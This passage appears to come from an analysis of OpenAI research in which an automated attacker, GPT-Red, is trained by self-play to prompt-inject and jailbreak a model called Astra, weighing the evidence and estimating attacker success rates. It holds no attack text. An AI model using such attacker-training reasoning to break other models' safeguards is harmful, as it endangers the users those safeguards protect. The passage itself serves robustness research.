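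Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations. Astra resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models, including jailbreaks from attackers whose output OpenAI had excluded from Astra's training. But in the system card, OpenAI credits Astra's robustness training in general, so the result is only weak evidence about self-play.

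Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to provide a better learning signal for the next attacker, but this requires the attacker to succeed sometimes. Astra is 99.99 percent robust to direct injections, so an attacker with 50 independent practice queries per attempt would succeed in about 0.5 percent of attempts. The attacker in the worked example learned almost nothing at that rate. Future attackers may therefore have to start against easier or earlier defenders, or make much better use of each query.
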